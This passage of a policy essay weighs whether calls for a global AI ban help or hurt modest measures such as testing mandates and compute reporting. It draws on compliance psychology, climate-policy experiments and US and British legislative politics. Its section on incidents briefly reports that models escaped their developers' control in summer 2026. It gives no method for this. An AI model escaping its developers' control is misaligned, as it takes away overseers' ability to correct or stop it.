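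The call for a global ban might have made it easier for the British government to defend delaying its AI bill. ControlAI wants the ban to be global because a ban in one country wouldn't stop development elsewhere. A government can agree that the problem is global and then conclude that domestic rules should wait. The same reasoning has come up in Washington, where Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A testing mandate is less open to this objection, since a country can test the models that companies sell there whatever other countries do. There is no direct evidence that the ban campaign delayed the British bill, which the government had been putting off for two years anyway. At most, the campaign has helped change what ministers say about AI.

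### Incidents and elections explain more

The incidents of summer 2026, in which models escaped their developers' control, affected both the modest FRONTIER Act and the demand for a pause. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that Sanders cited them on 10 August when he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that two weeks later, ten days before the ban announcement, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident is enough to explain why he wanted a stricter bill.

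Warnings from employees and former insiders probably added to the pressure. Hashim thinks the political landscape changed after a summer of incidents and employee warnings of disaster. In October, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. These warnings are hard to separate from the ban campaign because some of the same people support both. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

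Elections have had the biggest effects, in both directions. The change of president ended Biden's reporting rule, but testing mandates now have a better chance because Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan plans to push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and for a law making clear that companies can be liable when their AI causes harm. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress if it hasn't passed, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

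Politicians' ambitions matter too. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates released AI plans in September, and one of them, Newsom, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. He had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, but now he was competing for voters who worried about AI. Most voters wanted new regulations, according to an October poll that AsiaOne cites.

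President Trump's opposition to mandatory AI rules also limits how much calls for a ban could help modest measures pass. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for such rules, and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he treats a testing mandate and a ban as parts of the same scheme, he won't sign the mandate just because it looks moderate beside the ban. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks Democrats might instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

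Incidents, elections and industry money are all known to affect legislation, and together they explain most of what happened to the modest bills, leaving little to attribute to the ban demand. The evidence doesn't rule out that the demand helped, since opponents have spent heavily and the bills might have done even worse without it. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups funded by investors and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million.

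The next Congress should provide better evidence. Trahan's proposal will return with the same sponsor, a friendlier majority and louder calls for a pause. A stricter text would be weak evidence that those calls had an effect, because a Democratic majority would probably want one anyway. The evidence would be stronger if moderate Democrats or Republicans who had ignored the FRONTIER Act began to support its successor and cited the ban bill as their reason.

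### What if company leaders want to slow down too?

By September 2026, people inside the AI industry were also calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among the leaders calling for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on the day Sanders unveiled the ban bill, tech executives were urging the United Nations to act. OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model in August but released it a few weeks later.

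Sen. Bernie Sanders has used AI companies' own statements to make his demand look less extreme. When his office announced the bill, it quoted earlier statements in which Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders presented the bill as holding the companies to their word. Someone who wanted the ban only to make smaller measures look moderate would have no reason to do this, because that tactic depends on other people finding the ban extreme.

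If a pause becomes respectable, companies that have asked for restraint themselves could find it harder to call a testing mandate extreme. But people who want strong rules could also have less reason to settle for one. Hashim objected to Anthropic's draft partly because he thought the changed mood called for a federal bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, not a weaker one.

Industry support would also make the threat of a harsher law more believable, because a pause would be more likely to pass. But the threat might frighten companies less, because a pause that stops every competitor hurts a company much less than one that stops it alone. A company might welcome a pause that applied to everyone and still fight a permanent ban, or an American pause that left Chinese companies free to continue. The leaders' calls for guardrails therefore don't mean that they accept the Sanders–Casar bill, and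 Altman and Sanders are asking legislators for different things when they both say "slow down."

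## Is it better to start small, or to ask for exactly what one wants?

Campaigners who want a testing mandate could start with a smaller request or ask for the mandate directly, instead of opening with a demand for a ban. Starting small has about as much experimental support as starting with a large request, and it seems to work even when time passes between requests or a different person makes the second one, as is normal in politics. Its main risk is that people who get a small measure lose interest in a bigger one. Psychologists have paid less attention to asking directly, but this approach doesn't require campaigners to predict how an exaggerated demand will affect opinion.

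### Small requests that lead to larger ones

People who have granted a small request are often more willing to grant a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, first demonstrated it by phoning housewives in Palo Alto, California. Some of the women answered a few questions about soap. Three days later, a caller asked them to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the household products. Of these women, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who got only the large request.

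In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people to sign a petition or display a small sign. About two weeks later, a different person asked the same people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
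| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

Freedman and Fraser suspected that people who had agreed once came to see themselves as people who support good causes. Snyder and Cunningham later applied this idea to refusals.

The two-week gap and the new requester matter for campaigners because door-in-the-face needs the same person to make both requests, with only a short delay between them. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* confirmed that the delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. A legislator who votes for compute reporting in one session might therefore be more willing to support a testing mandate in the next, even if another group asks for it.

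The foot-in-the-door effect is usually much smaller than it was in 1966. The same meta-analysis put it at r = 0.17 even under the best conditions, barely more than the 0.15 for door-in-the-face. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 measurements of how doing one good deed affected what people did next. The good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with charitable or helpful requests, where the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If half of all the people asked agree, that means roughly 60% agree with the technique and 40% without it. In studies that gave people a chance to behave badly, such as by cheating, a good deed made them slightly more likely to do so.

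The 37 foot-in-the-door effects in this analysis came from small samples, half of them with 74 people or fewer. Ferguson and colleagues also left out studies in which the two requests came in separate sessions, so their figure can't show whether the effect would last until the next vote.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no clear effect in either country. No later study has found an effect as large as the original one.

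ControlAI's campaign in Britain looks a bit like the foot-in-the-door technique, since Alex Sobel supported its mild statement before he introduced a ban bill. But the politicians most worried about AI would probably be the first to sign a statement and to propose a ban, whether or not signing changed their views. Psychologists avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the small request.

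Political bargaining may also weaken the effect. The 1984 meta-analysis found that the effect depended on whether people received an incentive with the first request. This fits the idea about self-image, because someone who is paid for a favour can attribute it to the payment rather than to their own character. A legislator who votes for the FRONTIER Act mainly because it overrides state laws may not come to see themselves as a supporter of AI safety rules.

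### The ratchet

A ratchet is a sequence of small measures, each hard to reverse, that makes the next one easier. It can work even if nobody's self-image changes, because the measures leave behind offices, legal powers and habits. Some people in AI policy think the most effective lobbyists in Washington work this way, looking for small wins that are useful in themselves and bring their ideal policy closer. They point out that the farm lobby gets subsidies worth more than $10 billion a year by quietly making friends, without ever having had to make one enormous demand.

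Their main example from AI is the compute reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order. To collect reports, the government needs an office to receive them, officials who can interpret them, and legal authority to demand them. A later government that wants testing or licensing can expand that office instead of creating one. By then, companies and legislators may also consider it normal for the government to know about large training runs. They argue that campaigners who had asked only for their ideal policy would have got none of this.

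Trump's revocation of the order shows that small measures must be hard to undo if later ones are to build on them. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of Congress. California and New York copied the order's compute threshold into their own laws, and some expertise survived because the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025 instead of closing it. But the revocation ended the legal duty to report, which the order's supporters had hoped to build on.

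Another objection is that American legislation rarely moves in small steps. Congress passes fewer bills than it used to, and those it does pass tend to be big. Some are major laws, like Obamacare or the Inflation Reduction Act. Others are bills Congress has to pass, such as the one that renews the aviation regulator's powers, and members attach many smaller proposals to them. People who make this objection conclude that campaigners should ask for more.

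That conclusion seems right for major laws, because a group with a complete licensing bill ready could get much more from a burst of political will than a group with a one-page reporting rule. But starting small works better with bills that Congress has to pass. A sponsor can slip a reporting duty into a 1,000-page defence bill, while adding a ban on superintelligence would put the whole bill at risk.

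The last objection to starting small is that there may not be time for all the steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners have a 2% chance of winning licensing outright. If they start small, they have a 60% chance of getting compute reporting, then a 40% chance of building a testing mandate on it, and then a 25% chance of turning the mandate into licensing. Their overall chance of winning licensing is then 6%, and they would often get something useful on the way. But if there is only a one-in-three chance that dangerous systems will take long enough to arrive for all three steps, the overall chance falls to 2%, the same as for winning licensing outright.

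Supporters of the ratchet accept this reasoning if only about three years remain. But they think that with five years, a couple of early wins would leave campaigners better placed than holding out for everything would.

### When the small measure replaces the large one

A small measure can also reduce support for the larger one that campaigners hope will follow. In experiments on climate policy, researchers asked Americans about a carbon tax and about a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. The tax had 70% support when it was the only option, but 55% when people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

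Support for the carbon tax also depended on the order of the questions. It was 61% among people who considered the tax first and 43% among those who had already considered the nudge. The gap was about as large among graduates of a public policy school (76% and 59%), many of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Considering a nudge about pensions first had no effect on support for the tax, so people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies. They seem to have hoped that the painless measure would deal with the problem.

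Considering the nudge first greatly reduced support for the tax, but considering the tax first made no clear difference to support for the nudge, which was about 86% in either order. A maximal demand might similarly do little to help a mild measure that most people already like. But this wasn't a test of door-in-the-face, which requires people to refuse the larger request first, because most people who considered the tax first supported it.

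Companies' own promises can have the same effect as the nudge, as *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found with voluntary environmental programmes. In Egorov and Harstad's (2017) model, the contest between activists and companies leaves activists worse off and companies better off overall when a regulator is active, but pressure on companies helps activists when there is no active regulator.

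Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* point in the other direction. They suggest that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it can rise, perhaps because people notice that the issue needs regulation. The effect depended on people's politics. An AI company that starts testing its models for help with bioweapons might therefore convince some voters that the danger is real and others that the company has it under control.

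The climate researchers also found a remedy. Support for the tax was 72% among people who were told that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 60% among people who heard about the nudge without that information. Support for the nudge itself hardly differed (79% with the information, 82% without). So a campaigner who wants licensing could support compute reporting while saying that it won't be enough, and might lose little support for either.

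### Can anyone predict how a statement will shift opinion?

In 2026 some people who work on AI risk argued against all attempts to move the Overton window by saying something other than what one thinks. They accept that the window exists and moves. But moving it on purpose requires knowing who will hear a statement, how journalists will retell it, what opponents will make of it, and how others will respond to those opponents, many of whom are also trying to shift opinion. These effects are hard to predict, much as few people can get rich by forecasting share prices, even though those also move for real reasons.

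On this view, campaigners overestimate how well they can predict what will work, because people remember the strategies that seemed to work and forget the ones that had no effect. It is easy to explain in hindsight how gay marriage became popular, but much harder to predict which slogan will help.

Those who favor asking for exactly what one wants cite the history of AI risk as one example. For years, many people who feared extinction talked publicly about milder-sounding problems, hoping to build credibility first. Then AI suddenly became a major public issue, and prominent outsiders began warning of extinction without that preparation. The cautious people still had public positions weaker than their private views. Those who make this argument concede that the years of building credibility probably did some good.

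Their example of overstatement is "defund the police". After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, some activists hoped the slogan would make milder reforms look moderate, such as moving part of police budgets to social services. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defended the wording because "reallocate" hadn't started a national discussion. But Republicans associated Democrats everywhere with the slogan, and moderate Democrats spent two years disowning a position most of them had never held. The slogan was unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the reforms behind it.

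One objection is that many people who used the slogan may have meant it. Someone who thinks the police are too unjust to deserve funding would be misleading people by asking only for better training. Opponents will call this person's demand to defund the police a tactic and allies will call it honest, so arguments about motives often turn back into arguments about the police. Critics can reply that some of the movement's leaders said openly that they wanted to widen the range of policies considered acceptable, and that the criticism is aimed at this strategy, not at everyone who believed the slogan.

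The "defund" example also has the weakness that people making this argument criticize in others' success stories. It is an after-the-fact account of one slogan, and nobody knows how the reforms would have done without it. Some effects of an extreme proposal are also fairly predictable. In Simonovits's experiments, adding an extreme policy made the mainstream one look more centrist, but participants didn't see a month of advertisements claiming that the two policies were the same.

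The argument is strongest for public campaigns, where a statement reaches many audiences and its author may never learn what effect it had. It is much weaker for committee negotiations, where a sponsor knows the other members and learns within days how they reacted. For example, a senator who proposes a $50 million fine in the hope of settling at $10 million doesn't need a theory of how public opinion moves. The argument's supporters say they are unsure whether it applies to legislative bargaining at all.

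When campaigners ask for the policy they want, they also hear objections that can help them improve it. A group that wants a testing mandate but asks for a ban as a tactic mostly hears objections to the ban, not to testing.

### The case against understatement

In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI start-up Conjecture, and Gabe attacked understating one's views for tactical reasons on moral grounds. They had met many people in AI safety, business and politics who thought that work on artificial general intelligence should ideally stop but considered this impossible. These people therefore promoted only what seemed feasible and avoided saying anything that would make them look extreme.

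Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. They also think it fails as a strategy. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They tell experts who privately want a halt but keep quiet that "YOU ARE the Overton window", because each one's silence makes the demand look more eccentric and makes it harder for the next expert to speak up.

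Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. They report that the non-profit ARC called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the policies to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

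This is one of the clearer cases in AI of people using a call for a halt to make a voluntary promise look moderate. A company that opposes a testing mandate can use such a call in the same way. If legislators already see the company's own promises as the sensible middle, the company doesn't have to argue that the mandate is extreme.

Readers of the essay replied that asking for the second-best option isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20-an-hour minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another reader, who works in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement would have got far without compromising and starting from people's existing views. A third questioned whether most people at the organisations concerned really wanted a halt, and worried that the essay's standard would lead people to accuse those who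 honestly disagreed of secret dishonesty.

Whether candour does as much harm as people fear is partly an empirical question. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe, because listeners notice embarrassment. Listeners are more likely to respond seriously to someone who treats extinction as an obvious and serious danger than to someone who seems ashamed to mention it. Advocates of plain speaking also suspect that people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the listener would react badly.

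### The same objections apply to overstatement

A think tank that wants audits but calls for a ban also gives legislators a false belief about what it wants, so it too is lying by the standard Leahy and Gabe apply to understatement.

Overstatement and understatement also both rely on predictions about how public statements shift opinion. The think tank is betting that its call for a ban will make audits look mild, while a pause supporter who asks only for audits is betting that they will prepare people for a halt. If nobody can make such predictions, neither has good grounds for confidence.

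Legislators also lose information when groups ask for more than they want. Suppose 30 groups want a ban and 70 want a testing mandate, but 20 of the 70 ask for a ban as a tactic. Legislators then hear 50 groups call for a ban, 40% of which actually want a testing mandate. Once legislators find this out, they have a reason to discount the 30 sincere groups too.

If the think tank asked for exactly what it wants, its demand would still contrast with PauseAI's call for a halt, so it would gain very little by insincerely calling for a halt too.

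### Why a concession is hard to believe

A group that gives up its demand for a ban in exchange for compute reporting has to promise that reporting will be enough. Campaigners who think extinction is likely without a halt can't honestly promise that, and door-in-the-face has the same problem.

A group that would be content with reporting can make that promise honestly, but only by admitting that it never needed the ban. If it admits this at the start, nobody has to take its call for a ban seriously. If it admits this after the deal, legislators will discount its next demand and may trust its allies less too.

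A mass movement would also struggle to hide that its demand for a ban is a bargaining position. Volunteers give up their weekends for a ban because they think it is necessary. If leaders tell them about the strategy, they in effect tell legislators too, but if they keep quiet, they mislead their own supporters, who may keep protesting after the leaders have settled.

A sincere group can still offer something short of a settlement. It could say that compute reporting isn't enough but is better than nothing, publicly endorse the bill, help draft it, and thank the members who vote for it. An endorsement has some value to a legislator even if the campaign for a ban continues. The group might also promise not to oppose the bill's sponsors at the next election, a promise it could keep without changing its mind about the risk of extinction.

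This problem affects the threat of a harsher law. Sincere campaigners can't promise a company that the pressure will ease, while insincere ones could promise that but have trouble making the threat believable. Anchoring and contrast aren't affected, because they don't depend on a concession.

### What are modest measures worth if alignment is very hard?

People who want a ban disagree about whether modest measures are worth much effort. A lot depends on how hard it is to align advanced AI, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. If alignment is fairly easy, a testing mandate might catch most of the remaining failures. If it is very hard, tests could show that a model is dangerous, but nobody would know how to build a safe one.

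Even in the second case, modest measures could be steps towards stricter control. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes", or giving governments the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows they need to. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

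If that moment comes, a government that already knows who is training large models and where the chips are could act much faster than one that has to find out. For similar reasons, MIRI's treaty plan starts with tracking chips and reporting training runs. Governments also tend to use powers they already have, as the White House did when it used export controls against Anthropic's model.

Modest measures might also allow more time for safety research. Carlsmith estimates that, under ideal conditions, each year of delay to superintelligence must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He weighs that reduction against the yearly deaths and other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might prevent. By the same reasoning, a testing mandate that delayed everyone by three months would need to reduce the risk by only 0.025 to 0.25 points. But a national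 mandate wouldn't delay everyone, and if alignment is hard enough, three more months of research may achieve almost nothing.

The argument against starting small is that a modest law would use up the pressure for a ban. Legislators who have passed an AI safety act can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and may not return to it for years. Companies can present a passed test as proof that a model is safe, even if the test can't detect the failures that matter most. Auditors and regulators would also depend on continued development, because a halt would leave them with much less work. If preventing extinction requires a halt, a law that calmed the public without stopping development could be worse than no law. The experiments on carbon taxes make this fear fairly reasonable.

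The disagreement depends on how much a modest rule helps by itself and how it changes the chance of a halt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if development continues and a 70% chance if governments halt it, and that the chance of a halt is 5%. The overall chance of survival is then 13%. Suppose also that a testing mandate would raise the chance of survival without a halt from 10% to 12%. If the mandate also raised the chance of a halt to 8%, the overall chance of survival would rise to nearly 17%. If it instead lowered the chance of a halt, it would still be worth passing unless that chance fell below about 1.7%.

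A weaker law has much less room for error. One that raised the 10% only to 10.5% would do harm overall if the chance of a halt fell below about 4.2%. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has good reason to be choosy about modest measures without rejecting them all.

Compute reporting and emergency powers to stop a training run would help enforce a halt, so they are more likely to be steps toward one. A safety certificate based on a weak test is more likely to settle the issue without one. The wording of a law could also make a difference. For example, it could require the regulator to report each year on which dangers the tests can't detect, and allow it to tighten the tests without a new act of Congress. Carlsmith also warns that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, so a rushed law with a strict title could leave ban supporters facing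 a backlash with no gain in safety.
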